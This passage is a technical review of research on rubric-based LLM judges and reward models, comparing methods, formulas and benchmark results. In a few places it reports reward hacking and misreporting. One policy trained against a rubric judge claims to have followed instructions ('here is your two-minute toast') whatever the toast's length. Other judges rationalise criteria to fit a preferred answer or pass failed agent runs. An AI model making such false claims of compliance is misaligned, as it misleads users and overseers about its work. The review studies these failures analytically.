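With the rubrics, the judge seems to outperform the Qwen-based scalar model on RewardBench 2, but its score comes from a majority vote over ten attempts. The two models' domain scores may also have been averaged differently. For the larger Qwen3-32B judge, Xie and colleagues report 82.3% overall, but its six domain scores average 79.4%. They seem to have given larger domains more weight, whereas the benchmark's standard score weights domains equally. If the scalar model's 78.20% is a standard score, lowering the smaller judge's score by a similar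 amount would eliminate its 2.7-point lead.

The gain over the same judge without a rubric is more trustworthy because both used the same procedure. The rubric added about 6 to 7 points, regardless of how many votes the judge had. With Qwen3-32B, most of the improvement came on prompts with several right answers (from 56.9% to 82.4%), safety (77.1% to 87.5%) and factuality (65.7% to 74.5%), while maths improved by less than a point.

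How much the rubrics help depends heavily on the judge's earlier training. They raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on RewardBench 2 only from 43.8% to 45.4%. Comparing 70 pairs with 26 million is therefore misleading, because it leaves out the Qwen judge's earlier training and the larger model's contribution in writing the rubrics.

Xie and colleagues also trained a policy on preference labels from an Auto-Rubric judge. It scored 54.2% on Arena-Hard, slightly below the 55.1% of a policy trained on a Skywork model's labels. After a correction for style, the Auto-Rubric policy scored 57.0% and the Skywork policy scored 50.3%. The rubrics may have discouraged padding, but the Skywork result came from another research group, and the training conditions may have differed.

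### Criteria from contrasts and a filter

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also shows a language model the preferred and rejected responses, but uses the resulting criteria to train other models. The language model writes hard rules, which are explicit constraints from the prompt, and principles, which describe less obvious qualities. Seeing both responses should help it find criteria that separate them, such as correctness when both are fluent and relevant.

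A filter then removes unreliable rubrics. Let $\mathcal{P}_i$ be the set of response pairs for prompt $i$. The same language model judges each pair with the rubric, and the rubric passes if

$$\mathrm{Acc}_i=\frac{\text{number of pairs in }\mathcal{P}_i\text{ judged correctly}}{|\mathcal{P}_i|}\ge 0.5$$

Any pair that the model still gets wrong is also excluded. Four ranked responses make six pairs, so a rubric that gets four of them right would pass, and those four pairs would go into the training data.

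Liu and colleagues use these data to fine-tune two copies of Qwen3-8B. One writes rubrics from the prompt alone, and the other uses them to judge responses. Together they averaged 70.1% across the benchmarks, against 57.7% when Qwen3-8B did both jobs without fine-tuning. The judge was also trained on preference labels, so some of the gain may come from that training rather than from better criteria. In one case, a user wanted a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other judges chose a more elaborate response that was too long, while the fine-tuned judge checked the limit first and chose the shorter one.

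The filter rejects criteria that lead the judge to the wrong winner, but a criterion can pass without contributing to the right choice. Even "mentions a season" might pass if the judge would have picked the preferred response anyway. When a label is wrong, the filter can reject sound criteria and keep plausible ones that support the mistake. Auto-Rubric's test has the same weakness, and *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which extends the method to images, calls its own version only a "weak safeguard against self-reinforcing errors". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may still carry biases from the models and datasets.

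Findeis and colleagues test each criterion on pairs other than the one that inspired it. This makes them less likely to keep a criterion that only rationalizes a single label, but it doesn't remove a bias that runs through the whole dataset.

### Comments that give reasons

In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) learn criteria from comments that experts attach to particular passages. A comment such as "this claim needs a citation" gives a reason, which a label alone does not. Each criterion describes when to comment, what concern to raise, how specific to be and when the criterion does not apply, and it includes some examples.

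The method starts with a first rubric drawn from the comments. A model uses the rubric to predict what the expert said about each passage and records which criteria it used. An evaluator scores how well the prediction matches the expert's comment, from 0 to 10, and explains any difference. Another model then revises the rubric, using the recorded criteria to find and fix the one that caused a bad prediction. On research proposals, ten rounds expanded the rubric from five items to nine. One new item covered literature reviews that list papers without comparing them, and another covered things worth praising.

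Averaged over nine tasks, predictions scored 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 after refinement. They scored 3.97 when the model was given three similar past comments instead of a rubric. In the six domains with a reference rubric, refinement also improved coverage of its criteria by 1.17 points out of 10, but lost 0.19 points for including inappropriate ones.

Most of the improvement came on the seven tasks where a language model had written the comments from existing rubrics, so there was a clear set of criteria to recover. On one of these, cybersecurity, the score rose from 1.18 with no rubric to 7.43 with the refined one. On the two tasks with comments written by people, the gains were modest, from 3.00 to 3.42 on research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 on essays. A language model also graded all the predictions, and Yoshida and colleagues say its agreement with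 people needs more testing.

Comments can be incomplete too. A reviewer who doesn't mention the citations in a paragraph may have approved of them or not looked at them. Reviewers can also be wrong about their own reasons, and someone put off by a writer's tone may complain about the structure. Even so, a comment rules out many explanations for a preference that a label would allow.

### Several rubrics for the same labels

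Suppose that in 90 of 100 preference pairs, the winner both gives more concrete steps and sounds more confident. In five pairs it gives more concrete steps but sounds less confident, and in the other five it sounds more confident but gives fewer concrete steps. A rubric that rewards only concrete steps and one that rewards only confidence would each pick the winner 95% of the time, and adding more pairs in the same proportions wouldn't make either more accurate than the other. Yet training on the first should produce more instructions, and on the second, more bluster.

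Statisticians and machine learning researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a model describes "one arbitrary member" of the set of models that fit the data equally well. Another training run could produce an equally accurate model with a different explanation. The same caution applies to ARGO's rubric for Population A, since another rubric with a similar score might have ranked accuracy higher.

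Roy and colleagues' results show that equally accurate rubrics can differ in how often their criteria apply. AgentEval's four criteria, written without preference data, applied to 82% of UltraFeedback prompts on average, while AutoRule's 26 or so applied to 40%, but both rubrics were 68.2% accurate. Two rubrics with that accuracy could agree on every pair or choose different winners on as many as 64% of them.

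Two rubrics can also agree with the true outcomes about equally often but make different kinds of mistakes. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, learned a rubric from records of whether AI agents had completed customer-service tasks. It didn't agree with the true outcomes significantly more often than a generic rubric did, but it passed 11.5% of failed runs, compared with 17.3% for the generic one. The difference came from three runs, too few to rule out chance. If it is real, it matters, because a judge that passes failed runs trains the policy to produce failures that look like successes.

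Pairs are most informative when the candidate rubrics rank the two replies differently. For example, a designer could write a reply with clear steps and a hesitant tone, pair it with a confident reply that has no steps, and ask people which they prefer. Roy and colleagues use a related rule when they merge criteria. They treat two criteria as the same only if no response could score high on one and low on the other.

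### Deciding what to delete

Even if only one rubric fitted the labels, it might describe a bad standard. Findeis and colleagues tested this by reversing the human labels in AlpacaEval, a set of chat responses, so that the worse response counted as better. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels on 27% of new pairs without a constitution and on 66% with one learned from 65 reversed pairs, so the constitution described the bad standard well enough for GPT-4o to apply it. Such a constitution is useful for finding bias, but anyone who trains a policy on it without reading it will pass the bias on.

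Preference data can't determine which criteria to keep. If labellers favour replies that accept the user's premise, removing a criterion that rewards this will usually make the rubric worse at predicting their choices, so ARGO's objective would penalise the removal. Someone has to decide that agreeing with a false claim about sourdough is a fault. That will usually be the developer, whose judgment therefore still shapes the rubric.

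Population A's rubric also rewards a warm tone that matches the user's, which is harder to decide on than the sourdough case. Such a tone could be a step towards flattery or what people reasonably want from a conversation. Replacing A's preferences with B's would favour the judgment of experts who know OpenAI's policies, and ordinary users might like the result less. Roy and colleagues do not intend their method to learn criteria that should override preferences, such as minimum safety requirements.

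Deleting a line from the rubric may not remove the preference either. If the designer deletes "accept the user's premise" but leaves "use warm or confident language", the reply that agrees about the bright kitchen may still win. The judge may also score agreement highly even when nothing in the rubric rewards it. Sodhi and colleagues say it is still unclear how reliably developers can edit out an unwanted preference, or whether the edits lead to better policies. They propose training policies against judges that use the edited rubrics, then checking whether the targeted behaviour changes and whether new failures appear.

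## Letting the judge choose criteria for each case

A learned rubric applies the same criteria to every prompt in its domain, whether or not they fit. A judge can instead write new criteria for each prompt. Suppose a user asks, "Can you write a two-minute toast for my sister's wedding? Our dad died in March." A universal list of criteria is unlikely to include mentioning a dead parent briefly and kindly, but a capable language model might well add that after reading this request.

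The judge works in two stages. It writes criteria $c$ for prompt $x$, then an evaluation $e_i$ of each response $y_i$, which includes the score:

$$c\sim p(c\mid x),\qquad e_i\sim p(e_i\mid x,y_i,c)$$

The symbol $\sim$ means that the model samples its text, so a second run may produce different criteria and a different score. One model can write the criteria and assign the score, or designers can train a separate model for each job.

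### Before or after reading the responses

In this formula, the judge writes the criteria from the prompt alone. Some judges write them after reading the responses, and these judges can fail in different ways.

Suppose a model writes two toasts that are warm, last two minutes and mention the father tactfully, but the second describes a fishing trip with him that the model made up. A judge that sees only the prompt might list length, warmth and tact as criteria, and both toasts would pass. A judge that has read the toasts is more likely to think of "doesn't invent family memories", the criterion that separates them.

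But a judge that has read the toasts may already prefer one. If it preferred the toast with the fishing trip, it could write "includes a vivid personal story", and the criteria would only rationalise that choice. A reader would see a sensible rubric followed by a verdict that agrees with it.

Liu and Wang (2026) point out in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* that criteria drawn from the responses may also overlook a requirement that all the responses meet or all violate. If both toasts ran to six minutes, a judge looking for differences would have no reason to mention length. The omission wouldn't affect which toast wins, but it would matter if the designer reused the rubric on other toasts or trained a rubric writer on it.

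### EvalPlanner

Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, let the judge write any kind of plan, not just a list of criteria. Their judge, EvalPlanner, may plan to work out a reference answer, run through some checks or test a piece of code. They write the probability of verdict $v$ on responses $a$ and $b$ as

$$p(v\mid x,a,b)=\sum_{z}\sum_{e}p(z\mid x)\,p(e\mid z,x,a,b)\,p(v\mid e,z,x,a,b)$$

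where $z$ is the plan and $e$ is its execution, the reasoning in which the judge applies the plan to the responses. The sums cover every possible plan and execution, but in practice the judge samples one of each. The term $p(z\mid x)$ contains no responses, so the judge can't fit its plan to a favourite.

Saha and colleagues trained the judge on pairs whose better response they already knew. For general prompts, they altered the instruction, had a model answer the altered version, and used that answer as the worse response to the original. For maths, the worse response had a wrong final answer. The judge wrote five plans per prompt and carried out each plan eight times, four for each order of the two responses. A trace (a plan with its execution and verdict) counted as correct if it picked the better response.

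The judge first learned to imitate correct traces. It then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text in a pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Each pair had a correct and an incorrect trace with the same plan. The probability of the shared plan cancels out in the standard DPO formula, so this step mostly teaches the judge to carry out plans well. Only the imitation step directly favours plans that led to correct verdicts, although Saha and colleagues describe DPO as improving the plans too.

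Even that step can reinforce a bad plan. In their example, the user wants the name and type of an eatery from a description of a French pub called The Phoenix. The plan gives "French pub" as the correct type, so the judge marks both responses down for answering "pub", which is arguably correct. The judge still picks the better response, because the other one adds a location and price the user didn't ask for. Since that choice is right, the whole trace counts as correct, including the doubtful plan.

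To see which parts of the method mattered, Saha and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B on 2,500 maths prompts and tested them on RewardBench.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 84.0% |
| Trained to give only a verdict | 86.2% |
| Plans limited to a list of criteria | 83.9% |
| Plans limited to verification questions | 84.8% |
| Free plans | 86.8% |
| Free plans, with DPO | 90.5% |

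Free-form plans beat lists of criteria by 2.9 points, but they beat training without any plan by only 0.6. The largest gain, 3.7 points, came from adding DPO. The judge wrote the lists of criteria itself for each prompt, so the comparison tests the form of the plan and provides little evidence about criteria written by hand.

The experiment also used only one starting model and only maths prompts for training. A plan can settle a maths question if it includes a worked solution, which a list of criteria such as "accuracy" and "clarity" can't do. A list might work just as well as a plan for judging a wedding toast.

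Trained on the full set of about 22,000 pairs, the same Llama model scored 93.9% on RewardBench. Its score rose from 44.4% to 56.6% on a test of prompts with up to five constraints, but only from 50.3% to 50.9% on JudgeBench, which has difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. The last two tests count a judgment as correct only if it is right with the responses in both orders.

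### DeepSeek-GRM's principles and votes

DeepSeek-GRM reads the prompt and all the responses before it writes its criteria, which its developers call principles. It then writes a critique and scores each response from 1 to 10. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tested whether principles help models not specially trained to write them. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat prompts.

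| Judge | No principles | Its own principles | Filtered principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 59.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% |

The filtered principles came from GPT-4o, and the researchers kept only those that had led to correct scores. This filter used the answers to the test questions, so the last column doesn't show how well a judge could do without those answers. On a separate instruction-following test, both models did slightly worse with their own principles than with none.

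Liu and colleagues therefore trained Gemma to write better criteria, using a method they call self-principled critique tuning. In the first stage, the judge learned to imitate sampled judgments that gave the best response the highest score. The researchers left out prompts that the judge always got right. For some of the samples, they told the judge which response was best, and it sometimes took shortcuts in the critique, especially on reasoning tasks. A judge that already favoured one response might rationalise its choice in the same way.

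Liu and Wang avoid giving such hints when they build training data for their own system. A teacher model writes the rubric from the prompt alone and scores the two responses separately, without knowing which one people preferred. The researchers use the preference labels only afterwards, to discard cases where the preferred response didn't score higher. About 73% of cases passed.

In the second stage of DeepSeek-GRM's training, the judge receives a reward of 1 if it gives the best response the highest score and −1 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend directly on the judge's principles, so a bad principle isn't penalized if the best response still gets the highest score.

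The finished judge averaged 69.9% across several benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for a version that wrote no principles. A scalar Bradley-Terry model with the same base and compatible training data averaged 68.6%. The scalar model scored higher on questions with checkable answers (66.7% against 59.8%), so the generated principles helped more on other prompts.

Because the judge can write different principles on each run, Liu and colleagues also have it judge the same responses many times and add up the scores:

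$$S_i^*=\sum_{j=1}^{k}S_{i,j}$$

where $S_{i,j}$ is the score of response $i$ in run $j$. Suppose one run stresses humour and scores the toasts 7 and 8, a second stresses honesty and scores them 9 and 5, and a third stresses structure and scores both 7. The honest toast wins by 23 to 20. But if no run thinks of honesty, more runs won't help.

Average accuracy rose from 67.9% with one sampled run to 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. Part of this gain only makes up for the randomness of sampling, since a single run that always chose the most probable next word scored 69.9%.

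The best result, 72.8%, counted only 16 of the 32 runs, the ones rated highest by a second reward model. This was a scalar model trained to predict whether a judgment was correct. Readers can therefore see DeepSeek-GRM's principles, but not why one set was rated higher than another.

### RM-R1's task types

The judges in *RM-R1* (2025) sort each task into a type, then write criteria and a justification, which the developers call a chain of rubrics. In ablations, the developers found this sorting indispensable, along with good example traces and reinforcement learning. The survey of reward models by Liu and colleagues counts RM-R1 among the systems that generate their own criteria. The judges do write the criteria within each type, but the developers still define the types by hand.

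A mislabelled prompt can therefore get the wrong guidance, as in Weng and colleagues' system. Other judges keep a few predefined dimensions for every prompt and generate the rest.

### One standard for all the responses

Some judges score each response separately and write new criteria each time. Such a judge might write "tact" and "brevity" for one toast and "humour" and "vivid stories" for another, then give each a 9. The two scores aren't directly comparable because they measure different qualities. Comparing the responses in pairs avoids this problem, but a group of eight has 28 pairs, and GRPO needs scores for every group throughout training.

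*CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested a solution that needs less computation, in which the judge writes one set of criteria from the prompt and uses it for every response. The paper compared three ways of using Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba.

| Criteria | RewardBench (2 responses) | RewardBench 2 (4 responses) | RM-Bench (6 responses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 90.0 | 76.7 | 79.8 |
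| A new set for each response | 90.3 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| One shared set | 90.6 | 79.8 | 83.0 |

The shared set's lead over separate sets grew from 0.3 points with two responses to 1.0 with four and 1.5 with six. This fits the idea that inconsistent standards do more harm with more responses to rank, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways. The 0.3-point lead is probably too small to mean much.

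The shared criteria were also written before the judge saw any response, so the comparison can't show whether the benefit comes from sharing the criteria or from writing them without seeing the responses. Testing a judge that writes new criteria for each response from the prompt alone would separate the two explanations.

Hu and colleagues then trained a small judge, CE-RM-4B, to write better shared criteria. For each preference pair, it writes four sets of criteria and evaluates both responses twice under each set. A set's reward is

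$$\frac14\sum_{j=1}^{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}\mathbf 1\big[s_j^{+}>s_k^{-}\big]$$

where $s_j^+$ and $s_k^-$ are scores for the preferred and rejected responses, and $\mathbf 1$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If three of the four comparisons favour the preferred response, the set earns 0.75. The evaluations earn separate rewards, so the judge gets feedback on its criteria as well as on how it applies them.

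CE-RM-4B may also adjust a score for something the criteria don't cover, so it can penalise the invented fishing trip even if no criterion mentions honesty. But this brings back some of the inconsistency, since the judge may reward an unlisted merit in one response and overlook it in another.

Hu and colleagues also used the judge to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO. They compared this judge with a similar one that wrote new criteria for each response.

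| Test of the trained policy | Responses per group | Separate criteria | Shared criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 4 | 71.0 | 75.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 8 | 72.1 | 77.6 |
| Creative writing | 4 | 37.6 | 42.9 |
| Creative writing | 8 | 39.9 | 49.1 |

The advantage of shared criteria was again larger in the larger groups, especially for creative writing.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict these results. GPT-4o both wrote the rubrics and judged with them. When it wrote them from the prompt alone, its accuracy on JudgeBench was 42.9%, well below its accuracy without a rubric. When it was also given eight sample responses to write them from, its accuracy was 66.8%. On a large set of human preferences, the figures were 55.2% and 64.7%.

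The two studies may both be right, because they changed different things. Shen and colleagues scored both candidates with the same rubric, even when the rubric's writer had seen sample responses. Hu and colleagues' weaker method used a different set of criteria for each response. A judge may therefore do best with one rubric for all the responses, written after reading a varied sample of them. This explanation is tentative because the studies also used different judges and scoring scales.

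Shen and colleagues also refine criteria that fail to separate responses. If more than two of the eight sample responses meet a criterion, a language model splits it into narrower ones. For example, "Is warm" might become "mentions something specific the sister did" and "welcomes her partner into the family". With misleading and redundant criteria filtered out and the rest weighted equally, accuracy on JudgeBench rose to 70.0%.

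### Training the rubric writer and the judge together

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Rubric-ARM, in which one copy of Qwen3-8B writes a rubric from the prompt and a separate copy uses it to compare two responses. After a first round of imitation training, both models earn their main reward when the judge picks the response that people preferred. The judge also earns a format reward for addressing every criterion before it decides.

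If both models changed at once, each would be learning to work with a partner that kept changing. Xu and colleagues therefore alternate. They keep the writer fixed and train the judge on saved rubrics, then keep the judge fixed and train the writer. The judge goes first because updates to the writer are noisier. If the judge is right with probability $p(r)$ under rubric $r$, the variance of the writer's update is

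$$\mathbb E_r\big[p(r)(1-p(r))\lVert u_r\rVert^2\big]+\mathrm{Var}_r\big(p(r)\,u_r\big)$$

where $u_r$ is the direction of change that would make rubric $r$ more likely. The first term comes from the judge's unpredictability under a given rubric. The second arises because some rubrics work better than others, and training the judge on a saved rubric removes it. The proof that the writer's updates are noisier overall also assumes that its gradients aren't too small compared with the judge's.

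Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% on ten tests, compared with 70.1% for the OpenRubrics models, which had only imitation training. With the writer trained first, Rubric-ARM's average fell to 72.4%. About 70% of that drop came from one test of following precise instructions, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%, so training order may matter less for other tasks.

A rubric written from the prompt can keep the judge focused on what the user asked. In one example, a user gave a definition of war and asked whether a thumb war is violent. One response discussed the violence of real wars, and the other said that thumb wars are a harmless game. A judge without Rubric-ARM's rubric preferred the first response, judging it more detailed. Rubric-ARM generated a rule that the response must address thumb wars, and chose the second.

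Because the writer isn't given the responses, its criteria can't reveal to the judge which one was preferred. It can still learn a general bias, such as labellers' preference for long answers. Liu and Wang also note that the rubrics used in Rubric-ARM's imitation stage were produced by contrasting preferred and rejected responses, so the writer may miss the same things that method misses.

Liu and Wang trained their own rubric writer with a similar reward. After training, its rubrics led to more accurate preference judgments but agreed less with rubrics written by experts. They then used several reward models to train policies with GRPO. The policy trained with the most accurate pairwise rubric model claimed in its responses to have followed instructions, for example by writing "here is your two-minute toast" before a toast, regardless of the toast's length. It followed the instructions in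 IFEval less well than the original model did.

### Whether the criteria drive the verdict

Good criteria don't prevent a halo effect. A judge that prefers the toast with the fishing trip because it is longer and livelier may also rate it better on warmth, tact, timing and honesty.

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that training can make the problem worse. The paper's judge reads both responses, writes criteria, marks a winner or a tie on each, then picks an overall winner. If training rewards only the last step, nothing trains the judge to get the earlier steps right.

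To supply one, they trained a separate model, called a probe, to answer a narrower question. It reads the prompt, both responses and a single criterion, and says which response is better on that criterion or whether they tie. It never sees the other criteria or the judge's verdicts. The researchers then froze it, so that it couldn't adapt to the judge during training. The judge earns

$$R_{\text{crit}}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\big[\ell_i=\ell_i^{p}\big]$$

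where $\ell_i$ is its verdict on criterion $i$, $\ell_i^p$ is the probe's, and $m$ is the number of criteria. Suppose the probe finds the lively toast better on warmth, the two tied on tact, and the other toast better on timing and honesty. A judge that favours the lively toast on all four earns 0.25, whatever its final verdict. It earns up to 1 more for choosing the response that people preferred, and a little for the right format.

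A second training signal concerns the choice of criteria. The same model processes its own evaluation again with a good reference rubric in its input, and training gives more weight to the parts of the evaluation that become more probable. At test time, the judge has neither the reference rubric nor the probe.

Chen and colleagues tested the results against human feedback from HelpSteer3, which a language model had converted into reference criteria and verdicts.

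| Training | Final verdict correct | Criteria match the reference | Verdict correct on matched criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.75% | 30.18% | 58.62% |
| Reward for the final verdict only | 74.93% | 27.43% | 54.28% |
| Both additions, without the probe's reward | 75.56% | 32.47% | 56.45% |
| Both additions, without the reference rubric | 76.15% | 28.76% | 63.37% |
| Full method | 76.68% | 35.25% | 65.75% |

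The version without the probe's reward still had the reference rubric, and vice versa. Rewarding only the final verdict raised its accuracy by 2.2 points but lowered accuracy on single criteria by 4.3 points. A developer who tracked only the final verdicts would have missed that decline. The full method raised both accuracies, and most of the gain on single criteria depended on the probe.

The figures for single criteria are less certain than those for final verdicts because each row covers only the criteria that match the reference, and that set differs somewhat between rows. The probe may also be less independent than it looks, because it learned from evaluations in which a larger model gave its criterion verdicts together with an overall preference. If that preference influenced the verdicts, the probe could have learned the same bias. The human feedback reduces this risk somewhat because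 it came from outside this process.

To test whether a judge copies its verdicts on single criteria from its overall preference, a designer can change the criteria and see whether the scores change. This is more direct than looking for wrong verdicts, which could have other causes. Hu and colleagues found that when CE-RM-4B scored a response four times under one set of criteria, the variance of its scores averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 when it wrote a new set each time. The choice of criteria therefore affected the scores, though not necessarily which response won. A designer could also replace "doesn't invent family memories" with "includes a vivid personal story". If the same toast still won by the same margin, the criterion probably had little to do with the verdict.

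When the judge sees one criterion at a time, as in Weng and colleagues' rubric scoring, it has no overall verdict to copy. The score for tact could still depend on how favorably the judge rates the fishing trip.

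## Direct comparisons of human, generated and absent criteria

Researchers can also test whether criteria matter by changing only the criteria a judge is given. In 2026, several groups compared a judge without criteria to the same judge using criteria it generated, criteria people wrote, or criteria learned from preference labels.

### RubricBench

Zhang and colleagues assembled RubricBench from 1,147 preference pairs in existing datasets, including HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2. Two experts independently wrote criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses. A senior reviewer then merged their lists, keeping only the criteria both experts agreed on. Most of the rubrics have four to six yes-or-no questions. Each judge chose between the two responses without a rubric, with a rubric it wrote from the prompt, and with the human rubric.

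| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human-written rubrics than with rubrics they generated themselves, and the gap was typically about 27 points. With their own rubrics, they scored only 1.6 to 6.5 points higher than with no rubric, except in the case of DeepSeek-V3.2.

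People had trouble with the generated rubrics too. On a sample of 100 pairs, two annotators were right 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with rubrics from Gemini. This suggests the problem is more the criteria than the judges' ability to apply them. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the annotators did with no rubric, so it's unclear whether the generated criteria misled them or just failed to help.

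In one case, a user asked what 120,000 in savings would come to after 30 years, but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the missing rate. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred a response that had assumed 3%.

Sampling more generated rubrics didn't close the gap with human rubrics. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Having the judge revise its rubric also made little difference. With human rubrics, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 75.4% with two randomly chosen criteria to 85.3% with eight. Zhang and colleagues conclude that extra computation helps only when the criteria are sound. But each extra human criterion also adds a person's knowledge of the task, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. The 75.4% result is more informative,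 because two random criteria from a human rubric did better than any number of generated rubrics tested.

The size of the gap depends on the domain. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash, using OpenRubrics' instructions for writing criteria:

| Domain | Share of pairs | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 8.8% | 74.2% | 85.5% |
| Science and maths | 23.8% | 65.2% | 84.4% |
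| Coding | 23.9% | 59.0% | 88.2% |
| Chat | 36.5% | 54.4% | 82.1% |
| Safety | 7.0% | 25.3% | 91.3% |

The gap is smallest for instruction following, where the user states most of the requirements. It is largest for safety, where the judge often listed the demands of a harmful request as its criteria, so a refusal failed them. Whether to refuse depends partly on policy, which the annotators wrote into their criteria. Safety has few pairs, though, so the overall gap would still be about 24 points without it.

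### Pairs selected to mislead a judge

Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if it met at least one of three conditions. The first was that the prompt made several demands at once. The second was that the worse response looked better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. The third was that the reasoning several judge models wrote about the pair contained at least two kinds of error.

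The conditions on appearance and faulty reasoning favour pairs that holistic judges get wrong. That probably explains why GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 40% without a rubric, below the 50% expected by chance. The selection may also widen the gap between human rubrics and the judges' own, since a vague criterion lets the judge's preferences influence the verdict more. On ordinary requests, the gap could be much smaller than 27 points.

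Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison on the same pairs in *Support Vector Rubrics*. With human rubrics, GPT-OSS-120B scored 83.1%, close to the original 84.7%. Using its own rubric raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 40.2% to 46.7% in the original experiment but lowered it from 56.1% to 51.8% in the rerun. The two results without a rubric differ by 16 points, presumably mostly because of the prompts. Across the five judges in the rerun, accuracy averaged 57.4% with no rubric and 57.3% with the judge's own.

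Even the robust result doesn't support a universal list, because the experts wrote new criteria for every prompt. CheckEval is the closest method in RubricBench to a hand-written list. People choose its high-level criteria, and a model turns them into detailed questions. It recovered 53.8% of the annotators' criteria, more than any of the four fully automatic methods. But with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, it picked the right response 53.8% of the time, compared with 57.8% for OpenRubrics.

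### Gains and losses that cancel out

*Beyond Rubrics* compares judges with and without their own rubrics on RewardBench 2, whose pairs were not selected for misleading surface features. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 57.04% to 50.63% when it used its own rubrics, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's barely changed, from 68.27% to 68.69%. The table gives the change in percentage points for each domain.

| Judge | Factuality | Staying on topic | Maths | Precise instructions | Safety | Average |
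|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −6.6 | −0.9 | −8.8 | +5.6 | −37.7 | −9.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | −6.9 | −0.4 | −1.0 | +4.7 | −28.5 | −6.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | −4.8 | −2.5 | −6.0 | 0.0 | −21.7 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −4.1 | −3.3 | −0.4 | +4.5 | −3.9 | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −4.1 | −1.2 | +2.8 | +11.7 | −7.1 | +0.4 |

DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 45.00% to 56.67% on precise instructions and fell from 68.00% to 60.86% on safety, which its average doesn't show. All five judges lost accuracy on factuality and safety, and none lost any on precise instructions. This makes sense because a judge can copy "use exactly three paragraphs" from the prompt into its rubric, but it can't predict which false claim a response will make. Safety accounts for almost nine tenths of the drop in Qwen3-8B's average accuracy.

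The gains on precise instructions are less certain than they look. Scores in that domain move in steps of 1/180, which is consistent with 60 cases judged three times each. DeepSeek's gain of 11.7 points would then be about seven cases. This small domain also makes up a fifth of the average.

A better rubric writer, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, brought Qwen3-8B's average back up to 57.01%, almost exactly its score with no rubric. Qwen3-8B did better with these rubrics than with none on precise instructions (41.1% against 30.0%) but worse on safety (53.4% against 69.6%). Rubric-ARM trains its judge alongside a rubric writer, yet the judge scored 62.0% alone and 60.8% with that writer's rubrics. However, *Beyond Rubrics* uses the same prompt for every model instead of each model's own, which may have put Rubric-ARM at a disadvantage.

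The researchers sampled 200 of Qwen3-8B's failures in each domain and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash classify them using an earlier version of the RIFT fault types. It attributed 34.2% to missing criteria and 24.1% to misaligned or rigid ones. These percentages are of all failures, including many that would have happened without a rubric, since the judge was wrong 43% of the time on its own.

### Teaching a judge to reject bad criteria

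An average near zero could mean that the judge ignores its rubrics. It could also mean that good and bad rubrics cancel out. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, tested this with judges built on Qwen3-8B and Tulu 3 8B, using the hard comparisons in RM-Bench. They first measured how much a self-generated rubric $r$ changed the judge's probability for the correct answer $l$, given the prompt and both responses $c$:

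$$\Delta=p(l\mid c,r)-p(l\mid c)$$

Most values were close to zero. They then sampled five rubrics for each case and had GPT-5 grade them from 1 to 5. The next table covers 300 cases that had at least one good rubric (4 or 5) and one bad one (1 or 2).

| Judge | No rubric | Random rubric | Good rubric | Bad rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

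The judges were clearly using the rubrics. But the result is partly circular, because when GPT-5 graded the rubrics, it considered how well each one separated the chosen response from the rejected one. A rubric could therefore get a good grade because it favored the right answer.

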